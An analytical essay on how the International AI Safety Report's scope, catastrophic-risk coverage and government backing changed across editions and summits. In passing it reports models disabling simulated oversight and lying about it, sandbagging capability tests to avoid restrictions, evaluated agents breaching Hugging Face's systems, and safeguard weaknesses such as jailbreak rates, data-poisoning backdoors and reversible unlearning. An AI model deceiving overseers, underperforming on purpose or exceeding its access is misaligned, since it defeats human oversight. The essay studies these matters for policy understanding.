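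The reverse happened in 2024, when the UK government's web summary of the interim report left out weapons and cyberattacks. The likely reason for the difference is that Bengio, his writers and his office did the shortening in 2025.

The First Key Update's format is probably also one reason it concentrated attention on catastrophic risks. An update on what has changed since January will favour risks that change with each new model. AI's energy use rises steadily, so it rarely produces a development that needs attention within months, and it could be a serious problem without ever qualifying for an update.

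The Second Key Update by Bengio is harder to classify because it covers safeguards rather than risks. Its main idea is defence in depth, which means layering several imperfect protections so that one may catch what another misses. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers, and monitor how people use it.

Each layer has known weaknesses. Attackers given ten attempts could bypass a model's safeguards about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Developers can train open-weight models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed this with fewer than 100 examples.

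Much of this concerns weapons and hacking, but a good deal of the update covers watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated content, which are more useful against deepfakes. The update also reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a severe harm that is already occurring.

The companies' own plans focus more on catastrophe. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will test and control their most capable models. These frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. So any neutral summary of the companies' work on risk would have contained a lot of catastrophic-risk content.

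The update also describes government measures, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. This coverage of regulation goes well beyond the interim report's and is fairly close to what Ireland's nominee had asked for. The update leaves one subject to the February report, which has a separate section on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to resist and recover from harms that technical safeguards fail to stop.

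### A narrower report

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), keeps general-purpose AI as its scope and adds a narrower focus on "emerging risks". These are risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The change is easiest to see from the contents pages:

| Subject in the 2025 edition | In the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Fake content that harms individuals | Kept, with more on fraud, scams and blackmail |
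| Manipulation of public opinion | Kept as "influence and manipulation" |
| Cyberattacks | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept |
| Reliability | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept |
| Labour market | Kept |
| Open-weight models | Moved to the chapter on risk management |
| Bias, environment, privacy, copyright | Dropped |
| AI divide, market concentration | No section of their own |
| None | New sections on human autonomy and societal resilience |

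The number of risks with their own section fell from 13 to eight, and all three catastrophic subjects kept theirs. The main text shrank by about a third.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the dropped subjects in a footnote but don't mention that they also dropped the sections on the AI divide and market concentration. The report covers parts of these subjects elsewhere. For example, the labour section cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in rich countries as in poor ones. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, wrote in his foreword that the edition reviews "concentration of power", but it has no section on the subject.

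The emerging risks in the new section on human autonomy are far less severe than a pandemic. They are emerging because the technology is new and the evidence is thin. The section discusses whether people who rely on AI think less for themselves. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after three months of working with AI support. The section also covers AI companions, some of which have tens of millions of users.

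The section on autonomy also took over part of the older subject of loss of control. Researchers sometimes distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they stop being in charge. The 2026 section on loss of control covers only the active kind. This makes it more precise, but a minister who reads only that section will miss the passive kind, which can happen without any AI misbehaving.

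Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons for the narrower focus. First, the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest, so a careful review helps most there. Second, other assessments, including the one by the UN's new scientific panel, could cover the broader effects of AI.

Both reasons are sensible, but neither fully explains the choices. Energy use is clearly connected to frontier AI, because developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to build and run larger models. Yet Bengio expanded the section on the environment in 2025 and dropped it a year later, so a government that had asked for it got it in only one edition. The UN panel could not immediately fill the gap, because its first report did not come out until July 2026.

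Bengio did not publish the names of the people he had consulted about the narrower focus or of those who had disagreed. The list of writers changed along with the subjects. Emma Strubell, known for her work on AI's energy use, is not on the 2026 list. New names include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Sceptics were still involved. Sayash Kapoor was still a writer, Arvind Narayanan was still a senior adviser, and Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the previous edition's whole idea of safety, is listed as an informal reviewer.

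A report backed by dozens of governments rarely gets narrower, because every subject has a supporter who would have to give it up. Bengio's authority over scope as chair is the most obvious reason this one dropped the environment and privacy. At the IPCC, the member governments would have had to agree to an outline that left out both subjects. But no government is on record as having fought to keep them, so Bengio may not have faced much resistance.

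### The findings on misuse and loss of control

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025. It finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyberattacks. One developer reported an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only for critical decisions. There were no reports of AI carrying out a real attack alone from start to finish, and it was uncertain whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall.

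The claim that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" comes from the executive summary. According to the chapter, the competition's organisers had planted those vulnerabilities, although the agent also found some that were there by accident. Finding planted flaws is impressive, but it isn't the same as finding 77% of the flaws in ordinary programs. The summary's wording is a small error that makes the threat sound larger, which is the opposite of dilution.

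The findings on biological weapons are more mixed. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. One recent experiment found that AI without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone with tasks resembling those involved in acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier experiments had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

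Specialised biological tools are a separate concern. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Like the interim report, the 2026 edition covers these tools even when they are narrow AI, so the limit on its scope excluded little in this field.

On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues identify three things that would have to come together:

1. AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control.
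2. They have a propensity to use those capabilities in harmful ways.
3. People deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm.

The evidence for the first condition came mostly from laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Models also regularly recognised when someone was testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent one. The length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

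The section mentions that experts disagree about whether even human extinction is plausible. The 2026 findings are specific enough that later events could make them outdated.

Bengio and colleagues also added forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI's progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Forecasts with dates are much more specific than diplomatic language tends to be.

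### "Technical feedback only"

The 2026 edition includes a disclaimer that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The January 2025 edition has no such line about the panel. That line first appeared in the First Key Update in October 2025.

The disclaimer lets an official help check catastrophic-risk content, such as a chapter on biological weapons, without seeming to commit a government to regulating the companies involved. But it also makes the panel's support less meaningful, because a member who has only corrected technical errors has not agreed with the conclusions.

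Nobody has publicly explained why the line was added. It may have been meant to reassure reluctant governments, perhaps including the United States. The line was in print months before the United States declined to sign the final 2026 text, so it cannot have been a response to that decision, but American reluctance could have started earlier.

The word "only" may also understate what some panel organisations did. The panel advises the chair on the report's content, and the interim report's panel helped to shape its scope. The OECD has a seat on the panel and also developed the four scenarios. This work goes beyond technical feedback, though there is nothing improper about it.

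The older disclaimer also changed slightly. Until October 2025 it stated that the text "does not represent" the contributors' views, and since November it has included the word "necessarily". The new wording is more accurate, because Bengio is responsible for the report and presumably agrees with most of it.

### How the United States dropped off the list

The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce for the first full edition. That edition came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The July 2025 list of Bengio's panel shows that the United States still had a seat six months into the new administration, with Abby Warren, from the same department, replacing Khan.

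Both Key Updates describe a panel of representatives from 30 countries. That suggests the United States was still on the panel in late November, although the writers may have reused the sentence. The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries, the same ones as the July list except for the United States.

Bengio confirmed when the edition came out that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. What signing meant is a little unclear, since the published rules do not mention a signature and, according to the disclaimer, the panel endorses no policy. Declining to sign probably meant that the United States did not let its name appear. The Department of Commerce did not answer a reporter's request for comment.

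That is all that is publicly known. The reason is not, and there are at least three plausible guesses.

The missing endorsement may reflect a general US withdrawal from international arrangements. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, shortly before the report came out. A year earlier it had refused to join the declaration of the Paris AI summit. According to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*, the vice president argued that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". But the United States nominated Warren, or at least kept her on the list, after it had rejected the Paris declaration, so its dislike of such agreements doesn't by itself explain why it took part for months and then stopped.

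The United States may instead have objected to the content. American officials had read drafts, so they knew what they were declining to endorse. If they objected to a particular passage, the United States could have asked for a footnote recording its disagreement, provided that this right still existed after the 2024 rules expired. The edition contains no such footnote, and there is no public evidence that the United States asked Bengio to change or remove anything on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

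The third guess is that an official was happy with the text but couldn't get permission from someone senior in time. That would look much the same from outside, although the word "declined" suggests that somebody made a decision.

The United States withholding its support is the closest the project has come to a test of its governance, because the most important AI companies are American. The report still came out before the Delhi summit. At the IPCC, an American delegation that objected to the summary could have delayed it.

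The lack of a US endorsement doesn't seem to have hurt the science much, since American experts and companies still took part. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write the edition. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had not been on the previous edition's list.

Without US endorsement, the report lost political weight. It could no longer be cited as an example of American and Chinese cooperation, because China was on the 2026 list and the United States was not. The American government is also better placed than any other to act on findings about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and its officials can now more easily treat the report as other countries' work. Bengio said that the more consensus there was around the world, the better, but it is hard to tell how much US endorsement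 would have changed what any government did.

The United States read and commented on the drafts but did not endorse the final report. Without the drafts and comments, nobody outside the project can tell whether the writers softened anything in an unsuccessful attempt to keep US endorsement.

### What "backed by 30 countries" means

Descriptions of the report often refer to 30 or more countries behind it, a figure that is easy to misread because some totals include intergovernmental organisations. The 2025 edition had nominees from 30 countries and three organisations, the EU, the OECD and the UN, which Ali correctly counted as 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. For 2026, an abstract on Bengio's website lists 29 nations and the same three organisations, for a total of 32.

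The project usually describes its backing as "over 30 countries and international organisations". The phrase hides the American absence because it remained accurate after the United States, the largest AI power, left. The chair's office was already using it in October 2025, so nobody invented it for that purpose. Some readers also take it to mean more than 30 countries, plus the organisations. BISI, a British think tank, makes this mistake in its briefing on the 2026 edition.

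"Backed" is the vaguer word. The October press release describes the report as backed by the countries and organisations themselves. The February release, distributed by PR Newswire, describes it as backed by an advisory panel that includes their nominees. The February wording is better, but the panel members did not approve the text. It would be more accurate to say that 29 countries and three international organisations nominated people who could comment on the drafts. Only the British and Indian governments expressed more support in the 2026 edition, through forewords by their ministers.

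### After February 2026

There seems to have been no third Key Update. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, still calls the November publication the second of two. By early December 2026 there was also no sign of a public announcement of a third edition, a renewed term for Bengio or a permanent home for the project. The UK had promised to provide the secretariat until the countries agreed on such a home, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that the series has ended, and work on a new edition could be under way.

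But the kind of event for which Bengio had created the updates occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced a short brief on the incident. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system.

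These are nearly the same three conditions as in the February edition, which found that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The incident doesn't strictly contradict that finding, because people stopped the agents and the February definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The UN panel uses a lower threshold, that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The February finding, which was based mostly on laboratory evidence, still needed revising after seven months, and Bengio presented the new evidence through the UN.

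The UN panel's next full assessment, its annual report, will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. Bengio's series has no public date for its next report, and its latest assessment of loss of control is still the one from February 2026.

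## How coverage of catastrophic risks changed across the editions

The sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control grew a lot in January 2025 and shrank a little in February 2026, and most of their findings became firmer. If governments had diluted the report, these sections should instead have become shorter, vaguer or harder to find over time. The reasons for the changes are much harder to determine.

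### Pages and words

In the interim report by Bengio, cyber offence, dual-use science and loss of control fill about six of the 22 pages on specific risks, or 27%. Cyber offence has one page (44), dual-use science has two (45–46) and loss of control has three (51–53). These lengths are estimates based on the contents pages, counting from the first page of each section to the first page of the next.

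The same method gives these figures for the three editions:

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (pages) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons (pages) | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Loss of control (pages) | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| All three (pages) | 6 | 26 | 22 |
| All specific risks (pages) | 22 | 87 | 51 |
| The three as a share of specific risks | 27% | 30% | 43% |
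| Systemic risks as a share of specific risks | 41% | 45% | 24% |
| The three as a share of the main text | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| The three as a share of subjects in every edition | 43% | 53% | 50% |
| Words in the three sections (rough estimate) | 3,500 | 11,000 | 9,000 |

"Specific risks" leaves out the interim report's pages on cross-cutting risk factors and the 2025 report's section on open-weight models, because neither is about a single risk. The main text runs from the introduction to the conclusion.

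The rise from 27% to 30% is smaller than the uncertainty in the page counts. Sections in the interim report start partway down a page, and counting one page more or less would have changed its share to 32% or 23%. The three sections did grow in absolute length, but the page counts exaggerate the growth. The sections have more than four times as many pages in 2025 as in 2024, but only about three times as many words, because the interim report fits more text on each page. The word counts could be off by a fifth, but that wouldn't change this conclusion.

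The share of the chapter on catastrophic risks rose substantially in 2026, to 43%, because the edition dropped other subjects, not because it included more about catastrophic risks. If it had kept the six dropped sections at their 2025 length, the chapter would have been 38 pages longer and the share would have been about 25%, slightly lower than in either earlier edition.

A fairer comparison uses only the seven subjects that have a section in all three editions. On that measure, the share fell from 53% to 50% between 2025 and 2026. The sections on biological weapons and loss of control each shrank by two pages, while the section on manipulation grew by two and the one on reliability by one. The labour market section shrank by four pages, more than any other.

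The three sections on catastrophic risks lost 15% of their pages, the only reduction in their coverage that the figures show, while the main text as a whole became about 30% shorter. Passive loss of control moved to the section on human autonomy. The subject may therefore have kept most of its content despite the small reduction in pages.

### Three claims in three editions

A later edition can give a subject as many pages as before but make weaker claims about it, so the table compares short phrases from the executive summaries and from the full sections.

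| Claim | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, summary | "no strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | "some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" | "can provide information", including "expert-level laboratory instructions" |
| Biological weapons, section | "do not present a clear current threat" | "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts | "substantial uncertainty remains" about risk in practice |
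| Cyberattacks, summary | "not yet any substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | state-sponsored actors "are actively exploring AI" | criminals and state-associated attackers "are actively using" it |
| Cyberattacks, section | capable of "basic cybersecurity challenges and narrow cyber tasks" | "growing but currently limited risks" | "strong evidence" of use by criminals and states |
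| Loss of control, summary | "broad consensus" that current AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk" | the same sentence | current systems "lack the capabilities", "but they are improving" |
| Loss of control, section | "no significant loss of control risk" | not "any meaningful risk of active loss of control" | "early signs of relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable" it |

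The wording on cyberattacks changed the most, going in less than two years from doubt about what AI could automate to strong evidence that attackers were using it. The question of whether attackers or defenders will gain more remains open in every edition. The 2026 section by Bengio and colleagues also includes evidence of AI's limits. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

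The findings on biological weapons became firmer with each edition about what AI can do, but not about the danger. The 2025 section by Bengio opens with growing evidence that AI was lowering barriers for both novices and experts. The 2026 section stresses how little anyone knows about the effect on real attempts. One of its headings calls the evidence of real-world help "mixed", the word the interim report used for the evidence two years earlier.

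Two smaller changes also made the 2026 text on biology less alarming. The section's title changed from "biological and chemical attacks" to "biological and chemical risks", and the 2026 edition left out a 2025 line saying that some experts believe engineered diseases could be far worse than natural ones.

This change seems more likely to be a correction than a dilution. Much of the 2025 claim rested on tests of OpenAI's o1 model, in which evaluators preferred the model's plans for producing biological threats to plans by people with a relevant PhD 72% of the time. But OpenAI had not assessed how useful the model was to novices, and the experiments available by 2026 gave conflicting results on how much AI helped, so "uncertain" is a reasonable description of the evidence.

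The findings on loss of control changed the least. All three editions conclude that AI systems at the time could not cause it. The 2026 summary no longer mentions a consensus on this point and adds that systems are improving in relevant areas such as operating autonomously.

The description of expert opinion changed more. The first two editions divided experts into three groups, but the 2026 edition had only two, those who found the scenarios implausible and those who found them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". It no longer listed experts who expected a loss of control as a separate group.

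The 2026 section gives no reason for merging them, and there is no obvious evidence that these experts had changed their minds. Dilution could explain the change, because the new wording is true of nearly everyone who worries about the risk and hides how worried some of them are. But an editor could also have made it to shorten the sentence.

Other changes made the section more alarming. The first two editions used a comparison with computer viruses to show that a loss of control need not be catastrophic, but the 2026 section omits it. The 2026 section also defines loss-of-control scenarios more strictly, as cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", while the summary keeps the older, looser wording of no clear path to regaining control.

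The unexplained edits go in both directions, so they look more like ordinary rewriting by a new team than a negotiated retreat, which would probably have pushed most of them in one direction.

### What the summaries put first

The three catastrophic subjects appear in every executive summary, in the same order as in the risk chapter. By a rough count, they take up about 30% of the summary's text on individual risks in the first two editions and about 40% in the third. These shares are close to those in the chapters, so the summaries condense these subjects no more than they condense the others.

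The short lists at the front of each edition are more revealing. The interim report's highlights list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control alongside large-scale effects on jobs as risks that "could emerge", and add that researchers debate how likely they are. The key findings of January 2025 contain almost the same list, but state that evidence of the risks "is gradually emerging". Both lists follow a mention of existing harms, such as scams and biased decisions.

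The 2026 edition opens with a list of seven developments since the previous edition. The list has separate items on biological weapons and cyberattacks but none on jobs, and it doesn't name loss of control. The closest item is about models that can tell a safety test from real use. That ability is an important part of the case for worrying about loss of control, but a minister would have to know the argument already to make the connection. The executive summary, which starts on the next page, gives loss of control its own paragraph.

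Similarly, the executive summaries' paragraphs on loss of control have never used the word "extinction", although the reports' sections on loss of control mention it. The interim report's section did so only by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Since 2025, the key information box at the start of the section has mentioned that some experts take seriously "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity".

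The summaries never mentioned extinction, so later editions did not soften their wording on it. The omission could reflect caution about the most disputed claim in the report, or it could reflect diplomacy. If governments' sensitivities had any effect on this point, it was before the interim report came out.

### New evidence as an explanation

Stronger wording may reflect new evidence rather than the report's design, because the findings with the most new evidence were roughly the ones that changed the most. For example, AI companies began to report real cyberattacks that used their models. Models' results on cyber tests also improved quickly before the 2025 edition. In one competition to build systems that find and fix software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 21% of the vulnerabilities, and its successor o1, released four months later, found 79%.

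o1 correctly answered 80% of questions about releasing a biological weapon, up from 15% for GPT-4o. Accuracy at spotting errors in laboratory plans also rose, from 57% to 73%. These tests measure knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, so the report's findings became firmer about what models know but stayed uncertain about what people can do with that knowledge.

The kind of evidence on loss of control changed more than the conclusion did. The first two editions relied partly on mathematical models of idealised AI agents. The 2026 section drops most of the mathematics and relies on experiments instead. In some of these, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when given information that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. These results are more persuasive than theorems about idealised agents, but they come from a laboratory rather than from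 real-world use.

New evidence can therefore explain most of the changes without the four design choices. Those choices may still have mattered, because a design that protects writers from political pressure is supposed to let their findings follow the evidence. A review that faced no political pressure would produce the same text, so readers can't tell from it whether the protection had an effect.

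The evidence counts against the possibility that governments were blocking stronger claims, since there is little sign that the findings on cyberattacks lagged behind the incidents. It also counts against the possibility that Bengio was pushing the report towards his own fears. If he had been, the findings on biological weapons should not have become more hedged in 2026, and loss of control should probably have been at the front of that edition.

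### The same people, or the same template

The share of catastrophic-risk content could also have stayed steady because the staff carried over. All 16 members of the interim report's writing group worked on the 2025 edition, under the same chair, lead writer and scientific lead. People who have decided that a subject deserves a section are unlikely to cut it eight months later, so the stability between the first two editions is weak evidence about the effect of the rules.

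The 2026 edition is a better test of whether the coverage depended on who wrote it, because most of the team was new. Only 13 of its 33 writers had worked on the 2025 edition, and only four of those had also been in the writing group for the interim report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl replaced the previous leads. The catastrophic subjects still took up about half the space given to the seven recurring subjects, so their share did not depend on a particular group of writers.

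There was more continuity between the teams than these numbers show. The previous leads, Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, advised Bengio during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, when he presumably settled much of the outline. Bengio also appointed the new writers, and if he chose people who shared his view of what mattered, replacing most of the team would not have changed the report much. He is the only person whose influence these comparisons can't isolate, because he chaired every edition.

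The report's format may explain the change in coverage even more than its staff does. Each risk section in 2026 runs five to eight pages and follows a similar plan, with parts on recent updates, gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers. If every risk had received equal space, three subjects out of 13 would have had 23% of the chapter in the first two editions, and three out of eight would have had 38% in 2026. The actual shares were a few percentage points higher in each edition.

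Bengio therefore settled most of catastrophic risk's share of the report when he decided which subjects would have a section. After that, a panel member who wanted less on loss of control could have argued for months and removed only a page or two. The chair's power over scope thus looks more important than his power over wording, at least for the amount of space. The page counts can't show whether governments with power over the outline would have chosen different subjects.

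### Long sections and influence

A section's length is also a poor predictor of whether it will appear in the next edition. The environment had the longest risk section in the 2025 edition and none a year later.

A long section may even indicate that a risk is disputed. The 2025 text on loss of control runs to ten pages partly because experts disagree so much. It explains why capable systems might undermine human control, why the mathematics behind that worry may not apply, and why better training could make the problem easier or harder. A reader who finishes it may well be less worried than one who reads only the summary. The section on cyberattacks could be more persuasive even if it were shorter, because the attacks have already happened.

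Page counts also miss relevant material in the chapters on risk management, which cover safeguards against weapons misuse and methods for overseeing AI systems. Counting the relevant pages there would raise the total for catastrophic risks in every edition, but those chapters don't divide neatly by risk, so the figure would depend heavily on who did the counting. Page counts don't show whether anyone in government read the material.

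## What governments did with a report that recommends no policy

Governments have issued joint texts at three AI summits since Bengio began work on the report, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. An edition of the report came out shortly before each summit. In Seoul, ministers took note of the report and named biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight as possible severe risks. The Paris and Delhi texts mention neither the report nor those risks, although most of the report's findings on those risks had become firmer since Seoul. The report's rule against recommending policy may be part of the reason for the omissions.

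### Why leave out advice?

The main argument for policy neutrality is that it lets governments that disagree about regulation use the same evidence. The EU regulates general-purpose AI by law, while the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, 2026). If the report recommended an international licensing scheme, American officials would have to reject that recommendation, which would give them an excuse to ignore the findings on biological weapons too.

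Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, said at a seminar in Washington a week after its release that governments had faced many questions about AI without much consensus on the technical realities. He argued that policymakers should prioritize understanding the situation "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions" (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*).

Bengio describes it more as a division of labour. He told Transformer in February 2026 that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

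The report's neutrality did not keep the United States' support for the 2026 edition, but it may have helped its reception in China. Xu's article in China Daily, a state newspaper, covered the report favourably and discussed its description of China's AI safety framework. A report that ranked national rules would have struggled to get the same reception in Beijing, Brussels and Washington.

The argument against neutrality is that findings without advice are easy to praise and then ignore. A minister can call the report essential and do nothing, and journalists can't ask which recommendations the government has carried out, because the report makes none.

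Within the project, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, came closest to making this argument when he asked for coverage of regulatory approaches. Outside it, safety advocates have mostly blamed governments. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that governments "simply won't listen" to experts' warnings, and called for an end to non-binding commitments. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wanted the governments in Paris to commit to action on AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who advised Bengio on the report, wants binding international agreements. These complaints describe what critics of the neutrality rule would expect to happen under it, although they are not about the rule itself.

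A report could also set out what several policies would probably achieve without choosing between them. Seoighe asked for something like this, and the Second Key Update partly did it by describing what governments had already done. Comparing policies would make the report more useful to a minister who has decided to act. But governments would probably argue much harder over a paragraph on the costs of licensing than over one on virology tests.

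### Advice in the text, and advice that readers found

The International AI Safety Report has mostly kept to its rule against recommending policy, with a few lapses. The clearest is the claim in Bengio's interim report that the precautionary principle implies "an urgent need to broker consensus".

The January 2025 edition by Bengio relied on the evidence dilemma instead of the precautionary principle, but its conclusion still found an "urgent need to work towards international agreement". This is arguably a bigger lapse from recommending no policy than calling for "consensus", which could mean that scientists and governments should agree on the facts. "International agreement" sounds a lot like a treaty, which some governments oppose.

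The executive summary of the 2026 edition contains no such call. It also presents the evidence dilemma more evenly. The 2025 summary warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and the 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures or even cause harm. A government that prefers to wait can now find its main concern stated in the report. At least in these passages, the report became more neutral.

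The forewords don't follow the report's rule against recommending policy, because ministers write them. In 2025, the French and British ministers promised to support "bold and ambitious action" on AI's risks and benefits. Readers could easily mistake this promise for the report's own position.

Readers also find advice where the writers intended none. A heading in the 2026 summary states that layering multiple approaches "offers more robust risk management". The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) wrote in its summary of the edition that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches", and some news coverage also used "recommends". IISD also wrote that the report "calls for" strengthening critical infrastructure, which the executive summary only lists as an example of how societies can become more resilient.

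The first of these misreadings is quite reasonable. If several safeguards work better than one, developers should presumably use several, and few readers will care that the word "should" is missing. The statement is also mainly about engineering, so it doesn't settle whether governments should require layered safeguards by law.

Others found different advice in the report. Xu wrote that it highlighted "the urgent need for stronger international coordination", although the same article notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. Free Malaysia Today credited the previous edition with Bengio's own call for tighter regulation. The two were easy to confuse because, while presenting that edition, he said he didn't know how "we're going to get through this" without government intervention.

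### Three summits

The governments' own texts show how far the summits moved away from the report's subject. Each column describes the main text that ministers or governments adopted:

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | Ministers "note the publication" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named as a possible severe risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
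| Loss of control | AI that evades human oversight named as a possible severe risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cyberattacks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Uses of the word "risk" or "risks" | More than 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Notable absences | China | United States, United Kingdom | No leading AI power |

The Seoul text is longer than the others, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference in how often they mention risk.

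### Seoul

The interim report came out four days before the Seoul summit and was presented there as part of the main programme. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) collects the summit's texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration with an annex on AI safety science, in which they affirmed their intention to use assessments such as Bengio's "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Even with the qualifier "where appropriate", this is the strongest commitment any group of governments made to the report at these summits. The ten countries included the United States, the UK and France, but not China or India.

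The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. It describes how AI might help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, and how it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Of the 30 countries that had nominated members of Bengio's panel, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the list of ministers. The Independent reported that China had taken part in the talks but did not sign.

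The interim report probably wasn't the source of the ministers' language. Ministers had less than a week to read the published report, and their officials had presumably negotiated most of the statement by then, although panel members had seen drafts. The statement also reads more like a continuation of the Bletchley agenda than a summary of the report's cautious findings.

The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which AI's risks would become severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready to consider before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as the main result of the Seoul summit.

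The Seoul summit had already begun to widen the agenda. Its ministerial statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. So Tech Policy Press's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* exaggerated when it said the summit emphasised safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns".

### Paris

Four days before the Paris summit's main sessions, Bengio presented the first full edition at the École normale supérieure, a university in the city. The report got much less attention at the summit itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussion of it took place in a back room. Presentations on emerging security threats and company safety frameworks had to move to hotels around the city.

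Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet noted in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall promoted "Science, not Science Fiction", while the summit sidelined the scientists who had written the report. The *AI Action Summit Report* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was more sympathetic to the hosts. It called Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that wanted "tools not rules", and added that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK had suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read").

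The report was long, at 298 pages, but France's minister for AI had co-signed its foreword, which called it a landmark and said it laid the foundation for "important discussions" at the summit. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that France was "dangerously wrong to dismiss" the report, though he is otherwise quite friendly to French investment in AI.

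The final text, reproduced in Digital Watch Observatory's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), prioritizes access, innovation, jobs and sustainability. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. The only risks it promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", and it drops the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

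A draft leaked before the summit shows how little the report affected this text. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, the draft was dated 30 January, one day after the first full edition came out. Transformer later found that the final statement was identical, so the French organisers added none of the report's findings in the 12 days before the summit closed. They could have seen the findings earlier, since France had a member on the panel.

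The United States and the UK refused to sign, for different reasons. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that they had also insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environment and the UN. The final text covers energy use and mentions the UN repeatedly, so France did not meet two of the three demands. The draft of 30 January already left out existential risk, so it is hard to tell whether American pressure contributed to that omission.

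The British complaint was nearly the opposite, that the text didn't "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". This is consistent with Britain having commissioned the report, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). China signed in Paris, but Wildeford counted four Bletchley signatories besides Britain and the US that did not: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

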